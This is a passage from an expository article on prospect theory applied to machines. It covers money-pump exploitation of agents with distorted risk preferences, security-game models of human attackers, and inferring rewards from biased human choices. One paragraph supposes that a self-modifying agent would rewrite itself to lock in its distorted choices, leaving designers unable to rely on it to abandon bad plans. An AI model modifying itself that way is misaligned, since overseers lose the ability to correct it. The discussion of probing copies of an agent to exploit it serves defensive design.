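| 1% chance of $100 | $1.55 |
| One-in-a-million chance of $1 million | $28 |
| One-in-a-billion chance of $1 billion | $230 |

When the probability p of winning is very small, its weight shrinks roughly as p^0.61, while the subjective value of a prize of 1/p dollars grows as (1/p)^0.88. The value grows faster than the weight shrinks, so the price an agent would pay for this gamble has no upper limit. A value function that levels off for large gains would prevent this kind of exploitation.

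The last row is hardly credible as a prediction about people, because it lies far outside the range in which Tversky and Kahneman trusted their weighting formula. A program that uses the formula will still apply it at one in a billion, which makes the extrapolation a real weakness in a machine, though it is harmless in a psychology paper.

The seller does not need astronomical odds either. *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*, by Liu, Miller and Psomas, studies a simpler buyer who values money in proportion to its amount and weights all outcomes with one function. The seller can exploit this buyer if the buyer overweights some probability. If a 5% chance has a weight of 13%, as in the 1992 curve for gains, the buyer will accept a 5% chance of winning $1,000 and a 95% chance of paying $151. The seller makes about $93 on average, and this profit grows in proportion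 to the stakes. The seller can also repeat a smaller bet until the buyer is bankrupt, because the buyer finds each round attractive.

Hinnosaar (2016), in *On the impossibility of protecting risk-takers*, shows that a ban on lotteries may not be enough to protect risk-takers. In his auction, the highest bidder gets the object and the losers pay nothing. The winner pays only if the second-highest bid is close enough to the winning one, and then owes an enormous sum. The seller makes no random draws, but bidders still face a small risk of ruin. If their dislike of a loss grows slowly enough as the loss gets larger, the seller's expected profit has no limit.

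Hinnosaar writes that essentially all the CPT formulas in use meet this condition, but the 1992 parameters do not. For losses, the weight of a small probability p shrinks as p^0.69 and the pain of losing 1/p dollars grows as (1/p)^0.88. Their product therefore grows as p shrinks, but the condition requires it to approach zero. An agent with those parameters can be exploited with giant prizes but not, by this argument, with giant fines. A designer who caps how bad a loss can feel would create the weakness Hinnosaar describes.

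All these profits are unlimited only if the agent has unlimited money. Hinnosaar notes that in practice the limit is the buyers' budgets, not how much they value the object. The seller's budget matters too, because nobody should pay $230 for a chance at a billion-dollar prize that the seller could not deliver.

### Foresight and resolve

Defenders of such preferences reply that money pumps work only on an agent that treats each choice as its last. The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes this objection to Gustafsson's treatment of circular preferences, noting that an agent could look at the whole sequence of offers before accepting any. A "sophisticated" agent predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them. In the pump with the $40 ticket, it sees that it will sell the new ticket for $35 if the coin lands heads. It therefore refuses the first swap, which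 would exchange a 50% chance of $40 for a 50% chance of $35.

However, a trader can earn money from sophisticated agents, which foresee their own changes of plan, by selling them a way to remove later options. The agent in the earlier example faces a coin toss followed by a choice between a sure $40 and a 50% chance of $100. At the outset it would like to gamble, and it values that plan at $25. If it is sophisticated, it knows that it will take the $40 instead, so it values its position at only $15. It would therefore exchange that position for a 25% chance of $65 with no later choice, giving up $35 of the prize to remove an option that it could have declined for nothing.

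The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that agents should instead be resolute, choosing the best plan at the outset and carrying it out. A resolute agent accepts the first swap in the pump and then turns down the $35, so it keeps the 25% chance of $90 that it wanted. The economist Mark Machina defended a similar position in 1989, arguing that an agent that violates independence should not treat the rest of a decision as a fresh start, because risks it has already borne still count. In his example, a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than just give it to either child. Once one child wins, she has no reason to toss again, although before the toss she preferred tossing to giving that child the treat.

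The objection to resolute choice is that the coin in the money pump has already landed. The agent now prefers $35 to its ticket, and it is hard to see why it should act against that preference because of something that could have happened but did not. Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice. Bradley and Stefansson trace the wider dispute over whether sequences of choices show Allais's pattern to be irrational, from the 1980s to recent work. Machina's example seems to show that past risks can matter, but it works because fairness between the children matters. It is less clear why a gambler's past risks should affect the value of $35.

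An engineer can leave that question open, since a machine can follow a plan without finding it reasonable. Algorithms that maximise the CPT value of the total return produce a resolute agent if the designer freezes the policy after training. Algorithms that apply the distortion at every step produce an agent whose later choices match its plan, but which can still be exploited. It values a 25% chance of $100 at $14 if two coin tosses decide it and at $25 if one draw does. A trader could therefore get it to swap its two-toss ticket for a single draw with the same chance of winning only $60.

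The remaining reply, that an exploiter must know the agent's preferences and be able to offer the right trades, is often but not always true. *Revenue Maximization with an Uncertainty-Averse Buyer* (2017) notes that Azevedo and Gottlieb's gambles are not relevant to problems in which the seller must first find out what type of buyer it faces. But Ebert and Strack's gambler goes bankrupt in an ordinary casino, without a malicious third party, and a seller can set up one version of Hinnosaar's auction without knowing the buyers' preferences, valuations or number.

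### Machines that adversaries can study

An attacker can learn a program's preferences more easily than a person's, so keeping them secret protects software less. A person asked to price hundreds of gambles gets tired, gives inconsistent answers and may become suspicious. An attacker with a copy of a program can reset it after every question. If its answers are consistent, 14 yes-or-no offers can find its certainty equivalent for a $100 gamble to within a cent, and a few such values reveal its parameters. The attacker can then test a money pump in private before using it on the deployed system.

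Copying also multiplies small losses. The pump with the $40 ticket earns the trader $2.50 on average, which is hardly worth the trouble with one person but comes to $2.5 million with a million copies of the same agent. A person who has lost money this way may learn to refuse, but copies that do not share what they learn will all make the same mistake.

Resolute choice depends on memory, because the agent must know what it planned and what risks it has already taken. If a system loses that record during a task, it will evaluate the next offer afresh and behave like a naive agent. An adversary can therefore remove the protection that resolute choice provides by starting a new session or passing the second half of a deal to another copy. A sophisticated agent's foresight can also fail, because it can work backwards only from offers it expects.

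Limits on what an agent may accept protect it regardless of its memory or foresight. A cap on total spending, recorded outside the agent, limits every loss described here. Restricting the form of a deal can also help. Liu and colleagues proved that if a seller may randomise only over which goods the buyer gets, at a fixed price and from a nested series of bundles, it cannot earn more from their distorted buyer than from a risk-neutral one. If payments may also be random, the seller can earn more from an optimistic buyer. A purchasing agent that rejects every contract with an uncertain price would therefore be much harder to exploit, though it would also miss some legitimate deals. Designers who want only loss aversion can avoid most of the problem by leaving out probability weighting and fixing the reference point where no trader can move it.

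A naive agent that can modify itself has no reason to remove the weakness, because it believes that it will keep its plans. A sophisticated agent has a reason to make itself keep them, but not to become an expected-utility maximiser. In the example with the $40 and the $100, it would gain by rewriting its later self to gamble, since that raises the value of its position from $15 to $25. However, it judges that change with its present probability weights, which still make a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million a bargain at $20. It would therefore become resolute, locking in the choices that its distorted valuation favours.

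The same reasoning applies to a moving reference point. An agent that foresees the $17 loss in the ticket example has a reason to stop its reference point from moving, but it would fix that point at its current value and stay loss-averse. Self-modification could thus make the agent harder to exploit through a money pump while preserving its preference for long shots, and its designers could no longer count on its changes of mind to interrupt a bad plan.

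## Predicting human attackers in security games

Security software that decides where to post guards must predict what human attackers will do. Researchers have built prospect theory into such software and compared it with rival models in tests with human players.

Researchers usually describe the problem of protecting targets as a Stackelberg security game. A defender with fewer guards than targets commits to a probability of guarding each target. An attacker watches the patrols, learns these probabilities but not where the guards will be on a particular day, and then attacks one target. The guards have to move at random because a fixed schedule would show the attacker which targets were unguarded. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) reports that Los Angeles International Airport has used software based on this game to schedule security staff since August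 2007. The software assumes that the attacker is a maximiser.

### Eight gates and three guards

*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) turns the airport's problem into an online game. Three guards protect eight gates, and the player acts as an attacker who opens one. For each gate, the player sees the chance that a guard is there, the reward if it is unguarded and the penalty for getting caught.

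One gate has a guard 59% of the time, with a reward of 8 points for a successful attack and a penalty of 3 for capture. Its expected value to an attacker is 0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3, or about 1.5 points. Under prospect theory with the standard exponent and loss aversion, the reward has a subjective value of 6.2 and the penalty one of −5.9. If γ is 0.61 for both gains and losses, the 41% chance of success has a weight of 0.375 and the 59% chance of capture a weight of 0.468, so the gate is worth about −0.4. Yang and colleagues set γ to 0.64, which makes it −0.5. An attacker who could also choose not to attack would therefore attack this gate if they maximised expected value, but not if they followed prospect theory.

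Players have to open a gate, so each model's prediction depends on how the gates compare. The table shows one full game that includes this gate, with the guards placed optimally against a maximiser. The penalty is 3 at every gate.

| Gate | Chance of a guard | Reward | Expected value | Prospect-theory value | Players who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 8 | 1.5 | −0.4 | 6% |
| 2 | 44% | 5 | 1.5 | −0.4 | 11% |
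| 3 | 10% | 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 4 | 65% | 10 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 23% |
| 5 | 0% | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 6 | 25% | 3 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 12% |
| 7 | 62% | 9 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1% |
| 8 | 36% | 4 | 1.5 | −0.4 | 7% |

Apart from rounding, seven gates are equally good for a maximiser. Gate 5 is unguarded because its reward is too small to tempt one. An attacker who follows prospect theory would choose gate 5, the only gate without risk. People fit neither prediction, since a fifth of them took the safe point at gate 5 but slightly more attacked gate 4, which had the largest prize and the most protection.

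This matters to the defender because it loses 5 points when gate 5 is attacked. The standard method assumes that an attacker who finds several gates equally good picks the one that is best for the defender. Here that is gate 4, where the defender would lose 0.25 points on average. With the choices people actually made, the defender lost about 1.85 points.

### Methods for placing the guards

Yang and colleagues designed an algorithm for each of two attacker models. BRPT (best response to prospect theory) assumes that the attacker always picks the gate with the highest prospect-theory value. In effect, for each gate it finds the patrol probabilities that would make the attacker choose that gate with the smallest loss to the defender, and then uses the solution with the smallest loss overall. The curved weighting function makes this hard to compute, so BRPT approximates it with five straight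 segments, with an error of at most 0.03.

BRQR (best response to quantal response) assumes that attackers choose noisily but favour gates with a higher expected value, and that this preference gets stronger as the parameter λ increases. Even a gate with a low expected value for the attacker has some chance of being attacked, so the defender has a reason to guard it if an attack there would cause heavy losses. The resulting optimization problem can have many local maxima, so BRQR searches from 300 random starting points and keeps the best solution it finds.

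COBRA, which Pita, Jain and colleagues proposed in 2010, combines two other assumptions. The first is an anchoring bias, in which attackers see the patrol probabilities as more even than they are. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, write the perceived probability as a weighted average of the true probability and an even spread. With three guards and eight gates, an even spread is 37.5% per gate. If the bias has a weight of 0.25, as Yang and colleagues assumed for the game in the table, a gate guarded 59% of the time seems to be guarded 54% of the time, and an unguarded gate seems to be guarded 9% of the time. The second assumption is that the attacker may pick any gate that is nearly as good as the best one, so the patrol is chosen for whichever of these picks would hurt the defender most. Pita, Jain and colleagues tested COBRA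 on 218 people in 2,960 games based on the airport, and it earned the defender significantly more than the standard method did.

MATCH, which Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, introduced, does without a model of human error. It starts from a maximising attacker and limits the damage from any departure:

defender's extra loss ≤ β × attacker's own loss

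The patrols in the table break this rule by a wide margin if β is 1. An attacker who switches from gate 4 to gate 5 loses about half a point, but the switch lowers the defender's payoff by 4.75. MATCH would move some protection to gate 5, which gives a slightly worse result against a perfect maximiser. If β is very large, the rule has no effect and MATCH gives the standard solution. If β is 0, MATCH protects against the worst possible attack, whether or not the attacker has any reason to choose it.

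### Results with human players

Yang and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They estimated the models' parameters from 80 people, then tested ten sets of patrol probabilities in each of seven payoff structures on new players. They report that 80 to 91 people played each of these 70 games. Each player got 50 cents, plus or minus a cent per point, and the average bonus over 40 games was $1.45. Players learned their results only at the end, so they could not adjust to what had worked.

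BRQR did significantly better than BRPT with the standard parameters in all seven payoff structures, and better than COBRA in five. In the other two, BRQR and COBRA did not differ significantly. The published patrols and choices for the game with the unguarded gate give these averages for the defender:

| Method | Defender's average points |
|---|---|
| BRQR (λ = 0.55) | −0.96 |
| COBRA | −1.25 |
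| BRPT with a margin for error | −1.35 |
| Preparing for the worst attack | −1.77 |
| Assuming a maximiser | −1.85 |
| BRPT | −1.89 |

BRPT's poor result is weaker evidence against prospect theory than it looks, because BRPT and BRQR differ both in how the attacker values a gate and in whether the attacker makes mistakes. BRPT, like the standard method, plans for an attack on one predicted target, and the defender loses heavily when people choose another. Adding a margin for error like COBRA's improved the prospect-theory method a lot, and BRQR with λ at 0.76 was significantly better than this version in only four of the seven structures.

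A cleaner test compares the two models that predict a single target. Players chose the gate with the highest expected value 33% of the time and the gate with the highest prospect-theory value 29% of the time, so prospect theory had no advantage even when both models treated errors the same way. Fitting its parameters to the earlier group's choices did not raise the 29%. However, the fitting procedure allowed only weighting curves that exaggerate small probabilities and only loss-aversion coefficients of at least 1, so it could not have detected players underweighting small probabilities or giving losses less weight than gains.

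A margin for error also has a weakness, because the defender ignores every gate outside it. In another game, one gate had a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10 for the attacker. COBRA's patrols did not cover that gate, and 14% of the players facing them attacked it. The defender lost 6 points each time.

BRQR had led in earlier comparisons, but MATCH outperformed it when Pita, John and colleagues tested both in 104 payoff structures, using 363 people who played 8,823 games. In the 100 new structures, MATCH was significantly better in 42 and BRQR in six, with no significant difference in 52. Only 25 to 42 people played each of these games, so many of the 52 inconclusive results may hide real differences. The players' choices also departed significantly from the quantal-response prediction in 83 of the 100 structures.

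A badly chosen λ may have explained MATCH's wins. Pita and colleagues re-estimated λ separately for 15 structures where MATCH had won, and obtained values from 0.01 to 1.39. MATCH still won eight of the 15 and drew the rest, although its own β stayed at 1. A defender who had to estimate λ separately for every site from a handful of past attacks would be very unlikely to get it right.

### Attackers who add instead of multiplying

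Yang and colleagues had already noticed that people are drawn to the least-guarded gate. In two games chosen to test this, at least a tenth of the players attacked such a gate, where an attack was damaging to the defender. When a modified version of BRQR accounted for this attraction and assigned more protection to those gates, nobody attacked them.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, went further and dropped expected value altogether. Their model, subjective-utility quantal response (SUQR), keeps the noisy choice rule but scores each gate by simple addition:

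score = w₁ × chance of a guard + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty

From 33 people who played ten games, Nguyen and colleagues estimated weights of −9.85 for the probability of a guard, 0.37 for the reward and 0.15 for the penalty. Adding ten percentage points of protection therefore deterred players about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points. The formula makes little sense as a theory of rational choice, since a bigger reward makes a gate more attractive even when a guard is certain to be there. The researchers suggest that people rely on simple rules of thumb, which a sum may capture better than a product.

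SUQR's predictions passed a statistical test of fit in 51 of 100 payoff structures, compared with 8 for ordinary quantal response. But SUQR is not better in every game. With the estimated weights, it predicts that half the players in the game with the unguarded gate would choose gate 5, but only a fifth did.

The defender algorithm based on SUQR beat MATCH in 13 of 22 payoff structures and lost in one. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same scoring formula and a tuned β, the SUQR algorithm won in only five and lost in three. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a better account of what attackers find attractive, which helps both a defender who predicts attacks and one who only limits the damage from unexpected attacks.

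Nguyen and colleagues also tested current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit, as stand-ins for real attackers. These experts chose more rationally than the online players. Even so, the SUQR defence, with weights learned from the online players, significantly outperformed the method that assumes perfectly rational attackers. Its advantage over MATCH was more limited.

### Prospect theory in reverse

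SUQR leaves open whether people distort the probabilities before they add them up. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (Abbasi, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested this by comparing ten models on 167 online players. The game imitated opportunistic theft on a metro. Players travelled between six stations to collect stars while two officers patrolled. Players could see the share of time an officer spent at each station. A player who met an officer collected nothing there but was not penalised.

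SUQR again predicted behaviour better than quantal response, with a typical error of 0.170 compared with 0.187. Adding a probability-weighting function to SUQR reduced the error to 0.164, and adding a value function for gains and losses reduced it only slightly more. The improvement over quantal response was statistically significant, but the improvement over the best version of SUQR without prospect theory was not.

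The fitted probability-weighting curves had the opposite shape to the standard ones. Players treated a 5% chance of meeting an officer as about 3% and a 50% chance as about 77%, while the 1992 curve for gains gives 13% and 42%. They also gave gains more weight than losses. If real thieves behave this way, software with the 1992 parameters would overestimate how much light patrols worry them and underestimate how much heavy ones do.

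The result on losses is little evidence for or against loss aversion as Tversky and Kahneman meant it. A "loss" in this model is a move to a station with fewer stars than the current one, and a player who makes such a move can still only gain stars. The probability result is harder to dismiss, because players read the percentages. But they also visited stations repeatedly and saw whether an officer was there, so they were partly learning from experience. Abbasi and colleagues fitted the curve together with weights for distance and for how well connected a station was, so some of its shape may reflect those weights.

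### When the attacker model is wrong

Żychowski and Mańdziuk note that researchers have not agreed on which model of bounded rationality fits attackers best. They trained a neural network on past games to estimate a defender's results, without giving it any such model. It learned from 5,000 examples per game, all with simulated attackers, and few real defenders have that much data.

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, instead asked how well a quantal-response defence works when its assumptions are false. Their defender protects a computer network by placing decoys among machines with real software vulnerabilities. They trace most of the standard method's weakness to its assumption that an attacker who finds several targets equally attractive will choose the one the defender prefers. Creating such ties is often the best defence against a maximiser, but a noisy attacker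 spreads attacks across all the tied targets. In the gate game, the defender would have lost 1.23 points on average instead of the expected 0.25 if players had divided evenly among the seven gates that were equally good for them.

The quantal-response defence did better than the standard one in all 144 combinations of network, assumed λ and true λ. Rahman and colleagues also varied the rewards and costs in 25 ways and report gains of 46% to 175%. All of these attackers were simulated and followed the quantal-response rule, usually with a different λ from the one the defender assumed. Against 18 attackers, some of which used other decision rules, the defence won 12 times and narrowly lost four times, mostly to attackers who nearly always made the best choice.

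The percentages are also easy to misread, because a percentage gain in utility depends on where the scale puts zero. A 175% gain does not mean that the defence stops almost three times as many attacks. In the 16-machine network that Rahman and colleagues studied most closely, the gain was only 0.03 to 0.49 points on a score of about −77. With an older scoring of the same vulnerabilities, the tied machines differed much more in value to the defender, and the standard defence came out about 17 points below its predicted score. The more useful finding is that a defender can guess λ badly and still do no worse than by assuming perfect rationality, at least if attackers err in roughly the way the model assumes.

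### Use in the field

The Los Angeles airport system and a similar one that the US Federal Air Marshals have used since October 2009 both assume a perfectly rational attacker. According to Rahman and colleagues, the first deployed system to use quantal response was PROTECT, which schedules US Coast Guard patrols and began in the port of Boston. Żychowski and Mańdziuk also list software for fare inspections on the Los Angeles Metro and for patrols against poachers in a Ugandan national park.

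These deployments show that security agencies found the software usable, but not which attacker model prevents more attacks, because the experiments that rank the models measured points in online games. Incident records may not answer the question at an airport, since attacks are so rare that several years without one would be likely with or without good patrols. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers differ from online players and face decisions in a different form, and suggest starting close to the standard solution and adjusting the parameters as evidence comes in.

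Fare evasion and poaching happen often enough to provide such evidence, but the same people may attack many times. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* points out that existing models learn from past attacks without considering how attackers will adapt to their own successes and failures. A poacher who loses a snare at one waterhole may avoid that waterhole next time, regardless of the patrol probabilities.

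## Inferring what people want from biased choices

A machine that is supposed to help someone has to predict what that person will do and also work out what they want, whereas a defender only has to predict what an attacker will do. Working out what someone wants from their choices is called reward inference. It needs a model of how people err, because otherwise the machine can mistake an error for a wish.

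### A commuter who avoids the shortcut

For each possible reward R, meaning a description of what the person wants, Bayes' rule gives

P(R | choices) ∝ P(choices | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the probability the machine assigned to R before seeing the choices. P(choices | R) is the probability that someone who wanted R would make these choices, so it depends on the assumed model of human choice. The usual model is noisy rationality, the softmax rule without a preferred default.

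In an invented example, a navigation app watches a commuter. The main road always takes 30 minutes. A shortcut takes 20 or 36 minutes with equal probability, or 28 on average. The commuter takes the main road five days in a row. The app considers two explanations: either only time matters to the commuter, or the view from the main road is also worth five minutes. It starts with a 10% probability for the view and sets β to 0.5 per minute. The table compares a noisily rational model with one that also counts each minute beyond the usual 30 as 2.25 minutes:

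| Model of the commuter | Chance of main road if only time matters | Chance of main road if the view matters | Probability of the view after five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 27% | 82% | 97% |
| Noisy and loss-averse | 71% | 97% | 35% |

If the commuter is in fact loss-averse and indifferent to the view, an app using the first model would wrongly recommend the main road even on a day when the shortcut was certain to save four minutes. With the second model, it would recommend the shortcut.

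Watching the commuter on a day when the shortcut is a sure gain would help, because loss aversion makes no difference to that choice. But the commuter may have a meeting at a fixed time, and then a lost minute does more harm than a gained minute does good. In that case the factor of 2.25 is part of what the commuter wants. The commuter would make the same choices on every route whether the factor came from a bias or from a preference like this one.

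### Why behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person as a pair of a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. A pair is compatible with the person if running the planner on the reward produces what the person does.

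The first part of the theorem follows from pairing any reward with a planner that ignores its input and always produces the observed behaviour. The pair is compatible with that behaviour, so behaviour rules out no reward. More data cannot help, because the proof holds even when the machine can predict what the person would do in every situation. Whatever the machine does, some compatible reward makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

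The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and argue as follows:

1. Running a planner on a reward takes only a short instruction. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that produces the behaviour regardless. Another combines a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person happens to do.
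3. These absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest.

Preferring simpler explanations also fails to separate a sensible pair of goal and planning method from its opposite. If the commuter wants short journeys and plans in a loss-averse way, the same behaviour fits someone who wants long journeys but always acts against that wish, and this second description needs only two extra minus signs.

The last step in the argument is a conjecture. A sensible pair has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of information beyond the behaviour, partly because people disagree about what is rational. They cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Program length also depends on the programming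 language, so a language designed for the purpose could make the sensible pair the shortest, but the missing assumption would then just be hidden in the language.

To avoid the theorem's conclusion, a designer has to add assumptions about what people want or how they plan. One such assumption is that people are noisily rational, which rules out the commuter who always acts against their own wishes. Another is that the person's wishes are known in some tasks, so the machine can learn how they plan there and apply that to other tasks. It also helps to assume that the person plans the same way in similar tasks, but this isn't sufficient, because they could act against their wishes in all of them.

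Evidence about how a person reasons might also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want to win money and be judging the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging his hand from his manner. The two rewards are exact opposites. Someone who could read her reasoning would see which calculation she made, but would still need to know what each part of it meant.

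People constantly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree, so they must share some assumptions. The theorem does not settle whether a machine could be given the same assumptions.

### Assuming a bias

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) chose which biases to model in advance, then inferred their strength together with the person's preferences. Their main bias was hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. If k = 1 and each step is a day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. This person's preference will therefore reverse as the rewards get closer, which is called dynamic inconsistency. The simulated people could be either naive, meaning they didn't foresee such reversals, or sophisticated, meaning they did.

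One test of the model used a map with restaurants. A naive person who prefers the vegetarian café sets out for it, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated person takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The program applied Bayes' rule to every combination of possible values for the person's restaurant preferences, discount rate, choice noise and beliefs, such as whether a noodle shop was open.

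In one test, the person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. A model that did not allow for inconsistent choices inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The full model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, because the detour looked like an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed.

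The close match shows that the model reasons somewhat as people do, but people's guesses can be wrong, and these people were almost evenly divided. The method also cannot discover a bias that its designers left out.

### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner itself. They trained a neural network whose structure imitates step-by-step planning on 8,000 demonstrations in small mazes. Some of the simulated demonstrators planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, over- or underconfident about their moves, or inconsistent over time, and each type came with and without random noise.

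One method used 7,000 mazes with known rewards to learn the planner, then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. The second method had no known rewards. It first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. The table shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward:

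| Method | Average of 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Optimal but noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network, assuming noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learned with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Learned without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planning instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

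On average, learning the bias worked better than either fixed assumption. But Shah and colleagues judged the gain small compared with the loss from the network's imprecise planning, since exact planning recovered 98.1% for the optimal demonstrator. That comparison is slightly unfair to the learned planners, because exact planning failed almost completely when the same demonstrator was noisy.

The fifth row illustrates the theorem. Without the near-optimal start, the method inferred worthless rewards but was the best at predicting behaviour. In new mazes, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% with the start. A designer who judged the two versions by their predictions would therefore choose the one that failed to infer what the demonstrator wanted.

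### The cost of a wrong model

Chan, Critch and Dragan (*Human irrationality*, 2021) asked how much the model of the human matters when inference is otherwise perfect. They simulated people with several kinds of bias in 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. They then calculated the exact posterior from up to 30 steps of behaviour. Treating a biased person as noisily rational could leave the machine worse off than if it had kept its prior beliefs. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough to do much better than assuming noisy rationality. A model with the wrong kind of short-sightedness also did better.

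Biased people could reveal more about what they want than rational people if the machine had an exact model of their bias. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the reward, so the machine learned almost nothing about which reward the driver had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if the reward put enough weight on speed, and merged otherwise. Watching this driver was as informative as narrowing the four rewards down to two.

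In the random environments, every type of bias except the prospect-theory bias had some setting that revealed more about what people want than rational behaviour did. Chan and colleagues changed only how people valued gains and losses, not how they weighted probabilities, so a bias based on the full theory might reveal more. Still, their results give no reason to expect the preferences of loss-averse people to be unusually easy to infer.

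No model of a person will be exact, so it matters how quickly small errors grow. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a huge error in the inferred reward. Their proof places the person's departures from the model at exactly the actions that the machine observes, which is unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, they proved that

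expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where the divergence is between the person's real behaviour and the model, and c is larger the more sharply the behaviour points to one reward. Roughly, the condition requires that an action that becomes less attractive as some reward rises never becomes more attractive again as it rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

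They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before reaching the landing pad. A program had to infer the pad's position from this play, and its error shrank steadily as its model of the players became more accurate.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They worked out exactly which departures from a model keep the error below a given limit, and concluded that very mild departures can lead to very large errors. They agree with Hong's group about the worst case but disagree about how much it should worry a designer.

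*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee for people who are slightly mistaken about their goal or noisier than the machine assumes. Misjudging the noise level is fairly harmless, because it only multiplies the whole reward by a constant. But the guarantee requires a single reward, close to the true one, that explains the person's behaviour in every environment. Someone whose reference point shifts between situations may not have such a reward. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still learning a task. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring what a learner wants and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

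### Robots that expect caution

Prediction is easier when the robot already knows what is at stake for the person. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) gave robots a CPT model of their human partners and compared it with a noisily rational model. In an online survey, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would mean a fee for returning the car late. Most chose to stop, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and driving on was better on average. The CPT model fitted choices at 5% significantly better than the noisily rational model. When the chance was 95%, stopping was the best choice and the two models did equally well.

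In a second task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it fell 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people in an online survey chose the stable tower. A noisily rational model can never predict this, because the unstable tower has the higher average. Kwon and colleagues fitted the noisily rational and CPT models to these choices and tested them on the same choices, which favours CPT because it has more parameters.

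The laboratory study is better evidence that the difference matters. Ten people practised with the robot and then built one tower with each version. They built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisily rational robot predicted the other tower and often reached for the cup the person wanted. With the CPT robot, people finished significantly faster and the arm travelled a shorter distance. They also rated the work as more efficient, though their preference for that robot fell just short of statistical significance.

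With the parameters from 1992, the CPT robot would also have reached for the wrong cup. Those parameters give the 20% chance a weight of 0.26, which makes the unstable tower worth about 23 points. People had learned the odds from videos or practice, and people who learn odds from experience often give rare successes less weight. The CPT robot succeeded because Kwon and colleagues estimated its parameters from people doing the same task.

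Kwon's robots knew the points for each tower. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the harder case where a robot must learn the rewards and the attitude to risk together. A simulated robot moved among pedestrians, and simulated users compared pairs of actions, each with 50 possible outcomes. When the users followed CPT, a program that assumed expected utility kept choosing worse actions than one that fitted CPT, even with more data. When the users maximised expected utility, the simpler expected-utility program did better. A designer therefore gains from CPT only if users choose roughly as it describes, which this experiment could not test because it had no human users.

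### Discounting suspect answers

Developers of language models often have people compare pairs of answers, train a reward model on the comparisons, and then train the language model to score highly on it. The standard method uses one β for all comparisons. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead had another language model estimate the probability D that a bias had influenced each choice, and set

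β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

For example, with a threshold θ of 0.5 and a steepness k of 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. The second choice then has almost no effect on the reward model.

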